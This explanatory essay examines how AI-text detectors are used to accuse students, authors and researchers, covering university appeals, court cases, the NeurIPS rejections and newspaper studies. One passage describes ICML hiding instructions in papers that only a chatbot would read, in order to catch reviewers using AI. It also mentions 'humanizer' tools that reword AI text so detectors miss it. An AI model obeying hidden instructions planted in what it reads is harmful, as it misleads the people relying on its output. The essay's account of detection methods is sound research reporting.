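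Adelphi could have considered the two contrary results and still given them limited weight, because a weak detector labels a lot of AI text as human. Suppose AI wrote 15% of essays and Turnitin performs as its white paper reports, so that 97% of its flags are right. Suppose the other two detectors each catch 80% of AI essays and wrongly flag 5% of human ones. One contrary result would lower the chance that AI wrote the essay from 97% to 87%, and two would lower it to 58%. The last figure assumes that the two detectors make independent errors. They would probably miss some of the same AI essays, so the real figure would be higher, but the officer had no basis for ignoring the contrary results.

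### Telling the student

The OIA expects a university to tell the student in writing which rule it thinks they broke and why, and to share all relevant evidence, including the detector's report, in time for them to respond. Times Higher Education's *It is too easy to falsely accuse a student of using AI*, written by a lawyer, describes a British law student, Emily, who learned of the charge and the punishment in the same email. The markers had already given her zero, capped any reassessment at the pass mark and recorded the offense. The attached Turnitin report showed no similarities with other work, and she did not know how to challenge the verdict.

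Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct cases across nine campuses in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents cited by the Australian broadcaster ABC (Bergin, 2025, *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*). ACU called these figures "substantially overstated" but would not say how many students it had wrongly accused. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and that about half of its confirmed breaches involved AI.

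These figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of referrals were about AI, the other 10% could account for half of all confirmed breaches only if about 20% of referrals or fewer were confirmed, leaving at least 80% that were not. Either the internal documents overstate AI's share, as ACU suggests, or far more cases failed than the quarter that ACU reports, or many AI referrals ended in findings about something else. A quarter of 6,000 would be 1,500 dismissed cases, though a university may also dismiss a case against a guilty student for lack of proof.

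ACU students described long waits. ACU emailed its accusation to Madeleine, a nursing student, during her final placement and took six months to clear her. During that time her transcript was marked "results withheld", which she believes was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job. A paramedic student, whose essay Turnitin scored as 84% AI-written, asked for further evidence and received the same essay without the highlighting. ACU told another student that ten weeks was well within the time allowed, citing the number of cases and a shortage of staff.

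The university has since conceded that investigations "were not always as timely as they should have been" and said it regretted the effect on some students. It stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025.

A slow inquiry harms a student even if it clears them. White and Curtis (2026), in *Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, advise universities to keep investigations short. They surveyed 771 students at two Australian universities, 22 of whom had been through a misconduct investigation, and compared those 22 students' depression, anxiety and stress with those of more than 1,000 others. The group of 22 is small, the students were recalling how they had felt, and the investigations were for any kind of misconduct, not only AI use.

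### Drafts, notes and version history

Students have cleared themselves with records of their writing process since the first months of AI detection. In 2023 GPTZero flagged the work of William Quarterman, a student at the University of California, Davis. He cleared his name with his Google Docs edit history, and also showed that GPTZero flagged the Declaration of Independence and the Bible. The edit history was much stronger evidence. Those famous texts appear many times in language models' training data, which makes them unusually predictable to the models, so a wrong flag on the Bible is weak evidence of how likely a detector is to wrongly flag a student's essay.

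The OIA recommends that universities explicitly ask for notes and drafts. Some universities have demanded much more. ACU's integrity officers asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, though the university says it has ended this practice. "They don't have a search warrant," the paramedic student told the ABC, but students comply when they face the cost of repeating a unit. Demanding a search history when the only evidence is a flag in effect moves the burden of proof onto the student.

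A university may uphold a misconduct charge even when the student supplies drafts. In July 2025 the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) published summaries of six AI-related complaints. One, in its *AI and academic misconduct* series, came from a postgraduate whose essay cited works that did not exist and had been flagged by Turnitin. The student blamed poor note-taking and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay, but the university upheld the charge and failed the student for the module.

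Language models often invent references, so false references are evidence of AI use, but careless students also garble them. Earlier drafts can help a panel tell the difference. A reference that starts out correct and becomes garbled as the student shortens and moves it looks like a human mistake, while several false ones that appear in a single pasted block look like AI output.

Another student gave a panel plans and notes for an essay, but the panel compared the essay with other samples of the student's work and gave it zero. On appeal, the student pointed out that the software had flagged a previous essay that the university accepted as the student's own work. A previous wrong flag should lower a panel's confidence in the next one, since wrong flags tend to fall on the same students. The OIA also advises universities to tell students which earlier pieces they are using for comparison,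 so that students can explain any differences.

A student can retype an AI answer by hand and leave a plausible edit history, so the history doesn't prove that the work is the student's own. Missing drafts are only weak evidence of cheating, because many honest writers overwrite their drafts or work on paper.

### The conversation

Many British universities follow a flag with a viva, an oral examination on the submitted work. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) says the viva should focus on the content of the assignment, and that examiners should usually allow for the time since the student wrote it.

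One international student failed a viva after a Turnitin flag, and the university gave the coursework zero. The student appealed, arguing that a long gap between submission and viva had affected their recall and that they had used Grammarly believing the rules allowed it for non-native speakers. The ombudsman found the complaint justified (OIA, *AI and academic misconduct*, 2025).

Examiners can also misunderstand an honest answer. In *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem (2026) describes a non-native English speaker who mentioned in a viva that they had searched Google for synonyms. The panel treated the remark as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The OIA partly upheld the student's complaint and found that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native writers. Research on that question is mixed, and results vary by detector.

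A record of the conversation makes such mistakes easier to correct. Newby and his professor still disagree about a meeting that nobody else attended, but the panel in another OIA case had a full transcript of the viva to work from. The panel found the student guilty of undisclosed AI use and collusion, and the OIA judged the student's complaint partly justified.

Conversations with students also uncover real misconduct. In a third OIA case, a student told the examiners that AI had helped write their dissertation, which the student had not declared on the university's form. The OIA rejected the student's complaint.

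### The standard of proof and the "sole evidence" rule

Universities usually decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, which American universities call a preponderance of the evidence: whether the student more likely than not broke the rule. A flag can meet this standard by itself if a panel looks only at the detector's precision, the share of its flags that are right. In the earlier example of 10,000 essays, 200 of them AI-written, that share was 63%. A university that punished all 268 flagged students would meet the standard and still punish 98 who had done nothing wrong.

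Many institutions therefore forbid staff to rely on a flag alone. The ABA Journal quotes one such rule, which requires "additional evidence that a student used AI in an unauthorized way" to reach a preponderance of the evidence. Whether such a rule protects students depends first on when it applies. ACU says that it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence, but emails and documents that the ABC obtained indicate that it regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Even by ACU's account, a student could face an accusation based only on that report.

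The University of Melbourne requires staff to consider additional evidence before they report a student. The student union's advocacy service told Farrago, the university's student magazine, that many allegations in the months after the detector's 2023 launch nevertheless rested solely on its score. The service says that staff training and policy reforms in 2025 improved matters.

The rule also leaves open what counts as additional evidence. A second piece of evidence helps only to the extent that it is more common among students who used AI than among those who did not. If p₁ is the chance of seeing it when the student used AI and p₀ the chance when the student didn't, then

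odds of AI use after both = odds after the flag × p₁ / p₀

This holds if the second piece of evidence is independent of the flag. The table starts with a flag that has a 63% chance of being right and adds one more piece of evidence. The figures for readers come from Russell and colleagues' study of articles, and the viva figures are assumptions.

| Added evidence | p₁ | p₀ | p₁ / p₀ | Chance that AI wrote the essay |
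|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 63% |
| Suspicion of a reader who does not write with AI | 57% | 52% | 1.1 | 66% |
| Poor viva months later (assumed) | 80% | 40% | 2 | 78% |
| Suspicion of a reader who often writes with AI | 93% | 3% | 31 | 98% |

An ordinary teacher's feeling that an essay sounds wrong would satisfy the rule but add almost no evidence. Even the last row is too optimistic if the reader has already seen the detector's score, because someone who has just read "100%" is likely to find the essay's voice suspicious. It would be better to give a colleague the flagged essay and several by classmates, without the scores, and ask which ones look AI-written.

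Some accusers compare the student's work with an AI system's answer. At Minnesota, a professor ran the exam questions through an AI program, and the graders found examples and phrasing in Yang's answers that nearly matched ChatGPT's. An undergraduate suing the University of Michigan alleges that her instructor gave an AI system the student's own outline and treated the resemblance as proof. If that is true, the resemblance was not evidence of AI use, because any two essays written from the same outline will resemble each other. Minnesota's method is better, but to judge the match, the graders would still need to know how closely honest classmates' answers matched ChatGPT's.

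The rule requiring a second piece of evidence is therefore worth keeping, but it does little unless staff gather that evidence before they accuse anyone and can explain why an honest student would be unlikely to produce it. Panels that drop the detector face the same problem. Yang's panel did not rely on detector evidence but credited the graders' ability to recognize AI writing, though that ability can be very poor. It also had more specific grounds, including irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony.

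### An appeal to someone new

Adelphi's officer reviewed his own decision, which Marber held would make the right of appeal meaningless. In its note on the case, *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student*, the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore recommends that someone who took no part in the original decision hear the appeal. At Minnesota, a panel of five faculty members and students decided Yang's case, and a vice provost heard the appeal.

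A new reviewer needs a record of the original decision and the reasons for it. The OIA asks panels to give clear reasons, keep accurate records and explain why a lesser penalty would not be enough. It also favors an educational response to minor or first offenses. Adelphi's workshop was that kind of response, but the university also recorded a violation, so Newby still needed a real appeal.

Students in England and Wales can also complain to the OIA, the student ombudsman, which can examine a university's procedure without a lawsuit. The OIA received few complaints about AI, and suggests that lighter penalties may explain this. It rejected a complaint from an MBA student who had used a detector to argue that the feedback on a dissertation was partly AI-generated. The university replied that its markers follow a standard template. Like some essays, the feedback may have been formulaic without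 being AI-written.

### Where students lost in court

American students who cannot get a fair appeal may have to sue. Newby's case is the only clear win for a student among the six that GradPilot, which sells essay help to students, had listed by May 2026. Yang's case shows that courts give a lot of weight to procedure.

Yang took an eight-hour doctoral exam that banned AI tools in August 2024. He sent the university a 35-page denial and chose a formal hearing, at which an advocate represented him and could question witnesses. The panel ruled against him 5–0 and expelled him. As a foreign student, he also lost his legal right to remain in the United States.

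The hearing had weaknesses. Yang complained that he did not receive a link to some of the AI-generated evidence until the end. According to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), the chair stopped his advocate from generating new ChatGPT answers to challenge the university's comparison, because the committee did not create new evidence during hearings. New answers might have shown whether the matches were distinctive.

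Neither court thought these complaints sufficient. A federal judge dismissed Yang's suit on 31 October 2025, finding that he had received notice, a hearing and an appeal. The firm describes the dismissal as without prejudice, which would let him refile, but *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the judge dismissed one claim, that the expulsion was arbitrary, with prejudice. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion on 2 February 2026. The judges noted that Yang had known of the AI evidence for months, and they accepted the panel's view of the graders' expertise without testing that expertise themselves.

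The table gives the position of the other cases on GradPilot's list as of May 2026.

| Case | What the student's side alleges | What the court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Rignol v. Yale | National-origin bias and breach of contract, after GPTZero flagged a final exam and Yale suspended him | Refused an injunction in May 2025. Case pending |
| Doe v. University of Michigan | Disability discrimination, because an instructor mistook a formal style linked to anxiety and OCD for AI | Refused an injunction in May 2026. Motion to dismiss pending |
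| Harris v. Hingham (Massachusetts high school) | Unfair punishment for using AI on a history project | Refused to raise the grade or expunge the detention in November 2024. Final outcome unconfirmed |
| Kato v. Palo Alto (California high school) | Discrimination, after Turnitin scored an essay at 76%. The suit says the detector flagged boys far more often than girls | Nothing yet. Filed in May 2026 |

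A court's refusal to grant the student an injunction before trial does not settle who is right. The complaint in the Michigan case does not name any commercial detector. In the Yale case, Rignol, a French executive-MBA student, ran writing by Yale's president through GPTZero to argue that the tool is unreliable.

No court on GradPilot's list had ruled on whether a detector is accurate enough to use. Judges ask whether the university followed its rules and had a rational basis for its decision, and leave much of the academic judgment to it. A court can therefore uphold a wrong verdict that a university reached after a careful hearing, and a student can win without proving who wrote the essay.

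### Whether EU law covers essay detectors

In the European Union, the AI Act may eventually impose duties on schools and vendors before a case reaches court. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests". Software that watches students through a webcam during an exam clearly fits that description, but an essay detector is harder to classify.

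Much depends on the words "during tests". If they refer to when the monitoring happens, a detector falls outside the category because it runs after submission. If they refer to when the student misbehaved, the category would include a detector used on a timed take-home exam like Yang's. Coursework written over several weeks is not a test in the ordinary sense, so a university could have duties for exam answers but none for essays, even though it runs the same program on both.

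One reason for the category, according to the Act's preamble, is that AI systems in education can determine the course of a person's education and career. A wrong finding about an essay can do that as easily as one about an exam. Annex III also covers AI that evaluates learning outcomes, but this is a weaker basis for including detectors, because they estimate who wrote a text, not what the student has learned.

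A vendor could still argue that its detector is exempt because a flag only prepares a teacher's decision. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only a preparatory task and pose no significant risk. The vendor's argument is stronger where staff investigate flags than where a flag leads straight to a grade of zero. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and lawyers could dispute whether judging a student's conduct from their writing counts as profiling.

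If the category does apply, vendors will have to state their detectors' accuracy in the instructions, and schools will have to assign competent people to oversee the detectors and to tell students that they are being used. A student seriously affected by a decision could ask the school to explain the detector's part in it. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

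## Accusing authors and researchers on a detector's evidence

A student accused of using AI can at least point to a university's rules, but authors and researchers deal with editors, conference organisers and strangers on social media, many of whom have no procedure for hearing them. Most of the prominent disputes of 2026 began with one product, Pangram, which rarely flags human prose in independent tests, so they show what even a good detector's flag can and cannot justify.

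### The NeurIPS position paper track

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has a track for position papers, which argue for a view. For 2026, the track's chairs required authors to write the final text substantially themselves. Authors could use AI in the underlying research, but they could use it in the paper only for copy-editing and similar peripheral changes. They had to declare any AI use and attest that they had followed the rule.

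NeurIPS (2026) announced on 2 June how the chairs would enforce this. They rejected 178 of 969 submissions before review, with no ordinary appeal, and said they would also reject another 123 unless their authors proved that they had complied.

The chairs accepted that an author could use AI responsibly, checking every line and using it only to rephrase their own ideas. But reviewers can't distinguish that author from a careless one, and they have to check the text. The chairs saw little benefit in AI-written argument that would justify this work.

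To find the breaches, they used Pangram, which cuts a text into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each one contains AI text. It flags a window if the probability exceeds 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged. A 4,500-word paper has about 15 windows, so it scores 80% if Pangram flags 12 of them. A paper can score 100% even if people wrote many of its sentences.

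More than a quarter of the submissions scored 100%. The chairs worried that one AI-written paragraph might cause the detector to flag a whole window of mostly human prose, so they ran the papers again with windows of about 100 words.

| Window length | Papers scoring 50% or more | 90% or more | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 to 350 words | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| About 100 words | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.2% |

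Shorter windows locate AI text more precisely, but Pangram misses more of it because each window contains less text. The chairs tested this on ten position papers that they had ChatGPT write. All ten scored 100% with the long windows, but only seven scored at least 90% with the shorter ones. At that rate, if every submission that scored at least 90% with the long windows had been wholly AI-written, about 30% of all submissions should have scored that high with the shorter ones. Only 12.7% did, so many of those submissions probably mixed human and AI prose, although ten test papers are too few to be sure.

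The chairs adopted the shorter windows and set these rules:

| Outcome | Score | Additional condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected, no ordinary appeal | 90% or more | None | 77 |
| Rejected, no ordinary appeal | 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, or had another paper rejected | 79 |
| Rejected, no ordinary appeal | 50% or more | The author had declared no AI use, or declared nothing | 22 |
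| Rejected unless the author proved compliance | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

At least 77 rejections were therefore based on the score alone. The number is probably higher, because 12.7% of submissions is about 123 papers, and some of those above 90% presumably appear in other rows.

### How well the chairs tested the detector

The chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The papers predate ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or more. By the rule of three, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.9%. If 700 of the 969 submissions were honest, about 13 of them would score 50% or more at that rate.

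The actual number is probably much smaller. Nakajima and Mizuno found one wrong flag in 5,000 abstracts, and a paper needs errors in most of its windows to get a high score. However, the chairs' published results for the 2022 papers come from the long windows, while they judged the submissions on the short ones. Published papers are also an imperfect control, because a detector's maker may have trained it on them as examples of human writing.

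To test whether Pangram could separate permitted AI editing from forbidden AI writing, the chairs took one 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alter it in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits and flagged the clearly forbidden ones, such as a passage that GPT-5.5 wrote from a one-sentence plan. When GPT-5.5 completed a truncated passage, Pangram never flagged it if the model had written 20% or less of the text.

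With only ten passages, the true error rate for any one kind of permitted editing could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The chairs acknowledged the small sample but took the results to suggest that papers with very high scores had broken the rule.

Karr and colleagues got a very different result. Pangram flagged 64% of the abstracts they had asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to refine, and chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. The two teams used different models, prompts and text lengths, and Karr's team used a threshold of 0.5, while NeurIPS used 0.75. If an author asked a chatbot to "improve" a draft, the detector could have flagged it or not, depending on details that the NeurIPS rule didn't mention.

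Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* describes how a rejected author's complaint on Reddit grew into a wider dispute. Critics called the chairs' reasoning circular and objected to their relying on a closed commercial tool. The charge of circularity fits part of the evidence. To interpret the surprisingly high scores, the chairs noted that Pangram had found far less AI text at comparable conferences. For recent papers, that comparison assumes Pangram is accurate, since nobody knows how much AI those authors used. The test on the 2022 papers avoids this problem because papers that old are unlikely to contain AI text.

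The chairs' supporting evidence also varies in strength. Several solo papers from one person in one season are some evidence of AI writing, because few people can write that many without it. Another rejected paper by the same person is weaker evidence, because a detector that wrongly flags someone's natural style may flag both papers.

A declaration of no AI use is not evidence of AI use, because nearly everyone who wrote without AI would make the same declaration. It only makes the offense worse if the detector is right. Under the chairs' rules, an author who scored 60% and declared some copy-editing could stay in the competition, while one who scored 60% and truthfully declared no AI use was excluded without an appeal.

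### The June appeals

The chairs gave authors until 15 June to send evidence for the 123 papers in the lower band. They asked for an online copy of each paper with its version history marked at three points: a draft from before any AI editing, the draft just after the heaviest AI editing, and the submitted text. Authors also had to analyze the differences between these versions to show that the AI had added no new substance and that a person had checked its changes.

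This test is sensible for authors who used AI within the rules, but those who used none have no AI editing to mark, so the standard form of proof does not suit them. The chairs said they might consider equivalent evidence. The AI policy had not told authors to keep a version history, so anyone who wrote offline and overwrote old files had less than two weeks to find another way to show they had followed the rules.

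NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many authors appealed or how many succeeded. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell how often a score between 80% and 90% was misleading. Even a low success rate wouldn't show that the scores were reliable, since honest authors without records would also fail.

ICML, another AI conference, gathered stronger evidence against reviewers who had broken its rules on AI. Its organisers hid instructions in papers where a chatbot would read them but a person would not notice, then checked the reviews for their effects. A reviewer writing without AI is very unlikely to produce a planted signal by accident. According to The Transmitter (2026), ICML rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of submissions, over violations of its reviewing policy. Some scientists objected to the hidden prompts, and the method can't catch authors who use AI, because the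 instructions are added after the papers are written.

### Counting AI text in newspapers

Pangram can also estimate how much AI text a large collection contains without judging any one writer. Russell, two of her earlier co-authors and colleagues at Pangram did this for American newspapers in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, an October 2025 preprint covering 186,000 online articles from 1,500 newspapers. Pangram labeled 9.1% of the articles AI-generated or mixed, according to the University of Maryland. The share was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

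The share of articles flagged was 4.5% in the opinion sections of three national papers (the Post, the Times and the Journal) and 0.7% in their news pages. Guest contributors wrote most of the flagged opinion pieces. The team read 100 flagged articles from across the sample, and only five disclosed any use of AI. The published version adds that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain invented claims.

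An estimate like this can tolerate some errors because researchers can correct for them. If m is the share of articles that a detector flags, and d and f are its detection and false positive rates, the share that AI really wrote is

b = (m − f) / (d − f)

With m = 9.1%, d = 98% and f = 0.1%, b is 9.2%, so the correction hardly changes the result. It matters more where AI text is rare. With the same f, about one in seven of the flags on the big papers' news pages would be wrong, and the formula doesn't show which ones. The estimate also depends on d, and will be too low if journalists use a new model that Pangram often misses.

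The team's comparison with GPTZero shows that two detectors can nearly agree on the share of AI articles while disagreeing about many individual ones. If the 1,000 articles compared were typical, GPTZero would put the share at about 9.0%, almost exactly Pangram's figure, because the disagreements in the two directions would nearly cancel out. But GPTZero labeled as human more than a fifth of the articles that Pangram had labeled AI.

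A student at Amherst College ran opinion pieces from the campus newspaper, The Amherst Student, through Pangram. The student's letter, *The Opinion Section has an AI Problem*, reports that 3 of 997 pieces from before ChatGPT had a probability above 10% of containing AI prose, compared with 93 (25.7%) of those published since. At the earlier rate, only about one of the 93 would be wrongly flagged. The student still declined to name the writers, citing a warning in The Wall Street Journal that such accusations could be defamatory.

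### Three op-eds in The Wall Street Journal

The newspaper team made its database searchable and named individual writers. James Taranto of The Wall Street Journal looked up three of the Journal's op-eds, ran them through Pangram's public website and asked the writers about them. Requarth quotes the results.

| The writer's account | Label in the database | Taranto's result |
|---|---|---|
| Uses no AI, but shows drafts to friends | AI | 44% AI, 56% human |
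| Checks grammar with ChatGPT, but pastes nothing back | Mixed | 100% human |
| Sometimes pasted AI-edited text back, but has stopped | Mixed | 100% AI |

All three labels changed in the rerun, and Taranto thought this was enough to discredit any accusation that rests on Pangram. An update to the detector between the study and the rerun, or small differences in the submitted text, may explain the changes. If so, they are not evidence that the detector behaves randomly, but they still matter to a writer named beside an outdated label. The newer results were closer to the first two writers' own accounts.

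The essayist deBoer found a related weakness by splicing human and AI passages together. In each of dozens of trials, Pangram rated the whole text either 100% human or 100% AI. Taranto's 44% shows that Pangram can report a mixture, but anyone who accuses a writer of having AI write part of an article needs that percentage to be reliable.

Jenna Russell, the study's lead author, told Taranto, "We do not accuse anyone of using AI". Requarth finds this hard to accept because her team published a table of named people with labels beside them. In February 2026, Russell had promoted the database on social media as a way to search for "AI slop", replying to a post in which Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, accused a Guardian journalist.

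### When the seller makes the accusation

Spero had run 871 of that journalist's articles, spanning six years, through Pangram. He posted that the journalist was increasingly relying on AI, and that Pangram had classified nine articles from two weeks in February as fully AI-generated.

This is better evidence than a flag on one article. If the journalist's natural style resembled AI prose, Pangram should have flagged many of the older articles too, and random errors would rarely cluster in one fortnight. But the pattern could also have appeared because the journalist or an editor started using a tool that rewrites sentences, which The Guardian may or may not allow, or because the journalist's own style changed. Requarth points out that people are absorbing the habits of chatbot prose. Spero's post therefore did not prove who wrote the articles, and it presented only one side.

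Posting such accusations also conflicts with Spero's own advice. In Pangram's technical report of February 2024, he and his co-authors warned strongly against using the classifier as the "sole arbiter" in academic integrity cases. Originality.ai, a competitor, goes further in its terms of service, which forbid customers to use its results as a basis for decisions with legal or material consequences for a writer, including decisions about education and jobs.

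Spero defends the accusations by pointing to Pangram's accuracy. He told The Atlantic that calling a text AI-generated carries "a huge weight" and that Pangram does so only because it is extremely confident. In The Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem*, the company puts its false positive rate at about 1 in 10,000, and Spero cites a test in which Pangram labeled about one in 70 AI texts as human. He also told NPR that Pangram can make mistakes, particularly on short texts.

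Requarth first argued that Pangram was suited only to studying populations. After arguing with Spero on social media, reading the technical literature and calling independent computer scientists, Requarth added a correction to the top of the article on 17 April 2026. In it, Requarth wrote that Pangram is quite accurate on wholly AI-generated text from the major models, even in short passages. Requarth withdrew the earlier claim and changed the article's title, but still advises caution about company-reported error rates and objects to Spero's public call-outs.

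The correction removes the simplest argument against verdicts on individuals, that the tool is too inaccurate, but the conflict of interest remains. Four people at Pangram, including Spero and his co-founder Bradley Emi, helped write the newspaper study. Its headline number gave publishers a reason to buy a detector, and Spero urged them to moderate AI content strictly. Pangram wrongly lists the study on its page of "third-party" evaluations.

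The study's figures could still be right, and the rough agreement with GPTZero supports the total. But a company that sells detection gains from each public scandal, even when the accused is innocent. Requarth suggests that Spero may be on a sincere crusade with too much confidence in the product, or may be running a clever publicity campaign, and doesn't choose between the two.

CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) reports that the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures raised nine million dollars for Pangram in July. Pangram also works with NewsGuard, which rates news outlets, and PubShield, which scans manuscripts.

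Its most visible deal is with the newsletter platform Substack, whose readers can now scan posts for AI text. Chris Best, a co-founder of Substack, argued that doubt about what is real undermines trust in writers, including those who use AI thoughtfully. One critic called the arrangement "guilty until proven human". Readers who scan a post don't have the writer's drafts and have no reason to ask for them. If they scanned a million human-written posts, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 100 wrong flags.

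### Novels, columns and an encyclical

In March 2026, the publisher Hachette cancelled the US release of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel, days before it was due. The Atlantic reports that Pangram's verdict was part of the reason. Hachette concluded after its own investigation that the book was probably AI-generated.

The same month, readers accused a writer in The New York Times's "Modern Love" column of using AI. They first pointed to the essay's style, which relied on short contrasts and groups of three, and people then posted detector results. In *New York Times Accused of Running AI-Generated Article*, Harrison Dupré treats the charge as unproven. One writer who had worked with the column's longtime editor said the style was the editor's. A later article in Futurism suggested that people who constantly consult a chatbot may pick up its style. No detector can show from the finished text which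 of these explanations is correct.

People also used Pangram to suggest that chatbots had written significant parts of an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV, a letter warning about the dangers of AI. This also remains unproven. Encyclicals usually pass through several drafters and translators, so even a correct flag would not show who had used AI.

In October, the novelist and journalist Vauhini Vara argued in The Atlantic that AI had generated the story that won the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing. The winner published a response. *Pangram is not an oracle* (Emily, 2026) used the case to explain why a detector's accuracy on a test set can't be applied directly to a single story.

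Some defenders of the accused argue that detectors mistake careful African English for AI prose. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) cites a test by the blogger Cremieux, in which Pangram flagged none of 150 articles published in the *Pan African Review* before 2024. Flags rose in 2024 and far more steeply in the next two years. This is good evidence against a general bias, at least for that journal, though a false positive rate of up to 2% is still possible. Pangram may also have been trained on the older articles as examples of human writing, an objection Cremieux tried to answer. The result doesn't establish who wrote the prize-winning story.

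Whitcomb's article also shows why a screenshot is poor evidence. It reproduces a post in which Spero asked a user why they had photoshopped a Pangram results page. The user's post has since disappeared.

Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter who has written nonfiction professionally for more than 20 years, told NPR in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that a prospective client turned her down after several detectors flagged her writing sample. She says no AI was involved. The client told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit, so it is unclear whether McGraw was rejected because of the flags. She has since stopped using em dashes and leaves out some commas, hoping to look human. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) also describes authors changing their prose because of the Pangram detector.

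Writers who want to deceive can evade Pangram. The Atlantic's reporter had ChatGPT and Claude write short articles, then put them through a "humanizer", a program that rewords AI text to avoid detection. Pangram classified every result as human-written. Public accusations therefore fall mostly on people who use AI casually, as Requarth notes, and occasionally on writers who did not use it.

In at least one case, the accused author confirmed the detector's result. The economist Claudia Sahm posted a Pangram result that labeled an entire Wall Street Journal op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as AI-written. According to Fast Company Middle East, Druckenmiller then told the news site NOTUS that he had used AI and was proud of it. His admission did not settle whether he had done anything wrong. The Journal did not add a disclosure, and a report in Jewish World Review quotes its defense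 that nobody could doubt the op-ed was "his genuine opinion".

After the dispute, Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reported totals without naming writers. Over a month, Pangram labeled 10 of 310 guest pieces in three publications at least 80% AI and another 40 partly AI.

### Who should have to prove what

The NeurIPS chairs placed the burden of proof on authors, arguing that the research community should not have to do the work of separating responsible from irresponsible users of AI. They have a point, because authors know how they wrote a paper and can document it more easily than anyone else. These authors had also agreed to the rule, and nobody is entitled to a place at a conference.

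These reasons justify asking for records if authors know in advance that they must keep them. The chairs expect audit trails to become standard in future years, which would be fairer than asking for them after the fact. But these reasons do not justify refusing to look at the records of 178 rejected papers. Appeals would have given the chairs more to read, but an author whose paper was wrongly rejected lost a publication and was in effect found to have broken a promise.

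An editor needs much less proof to decline a manuscript than to accuse its author. Neil Clarke temporarily closed submissions to his science-fiction magazine, *Clarkesworld*, in 2023 because it was receiving so many AI stories. He doesn't screen with detectors, but he told NPR that some could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," he said. Munger (2026) argues in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad* that journals should judge such papers on their quality. Munger had reported three apparently AI-written manuscripts to the journals that sent them for review, and all three declined to act on the suspicion.

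Judging a paper's quality avoids the question of who wrote it, which helps when the paper is bad. It doesn't help against a competent AI-written paper whose author lied about it. Munger is confident of recognising AI prose by reading it, but other readers often get that judgment wrong.

A publisher that cancels a contract should have to show that the author broke one of its terms. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, warned in May 2026 that a false positive can lead to an author losing both their contract and their reputation. Before cancelling, a publisher can ask for drafts, find out which tools the author and any outside editor used, and check whether the contract forbade them.

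It can also run the author's older work through the same detector, though published books are a poor choice. In late 2022, the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from her own 2019 book, and one detector rated a passage as machine-written with 98.7% confidence. The passage may have looked predictable because it was in a language model's training data, as with GPTZero's flag on the Bible. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, described this problem to NPR. A trained classifier may instead be biased toward rating the book as human if its maker had labeled it that way. Unpublished drafts from before ChatGPT avoid both problems. If the detector flags those too, the author's style is the likely cause.

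Anyone who publicly accuses a writer of using AI should bear the full burden of proof, because the writer has nobody to appeal to and strangers will rarely read a set of drafts. Spero could have checked his suspicion privately by taking the 871 articles to The Guardian's editors, who knew the paper's rules and could ask the journalist for drafts.

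## Checking news images with a detector

People also share screenshots of detector results alongside news photographs and videos. If a detector wrongly flags a real image as AI-generated, the error can damage the photographer's reputation and help someone deny that the pictured event happened. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, because they can then dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

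People can dismiss real footage as AI without using a detector. Poynter (2026) describes how, days after federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, people insisted that a video of an earlier encounter between Pretti and federal officers was AI. Calling a true report machine-made takes almost no effort, as Tech Policy Press points out. A detector's flag adds a number that looks like proof.

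### Why detectors flag real photographs

Most image detectors are classifiers and, like text detectors, do worst on material unlike their training data. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told the technology news site 404 Media in 2023 that such tools were about 90% accurate at best and made many mistakes on low-resolution images.

News photographs often reach a detector in poor condition. Social networks compress pictures, users crop and resize them, and many people save a screenshot instead of the file. In GIJN's *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year*, two researchers at WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video evidence, explain that a detector's training set can't cover every such change, even when it includes some compressed and blurred pictures.

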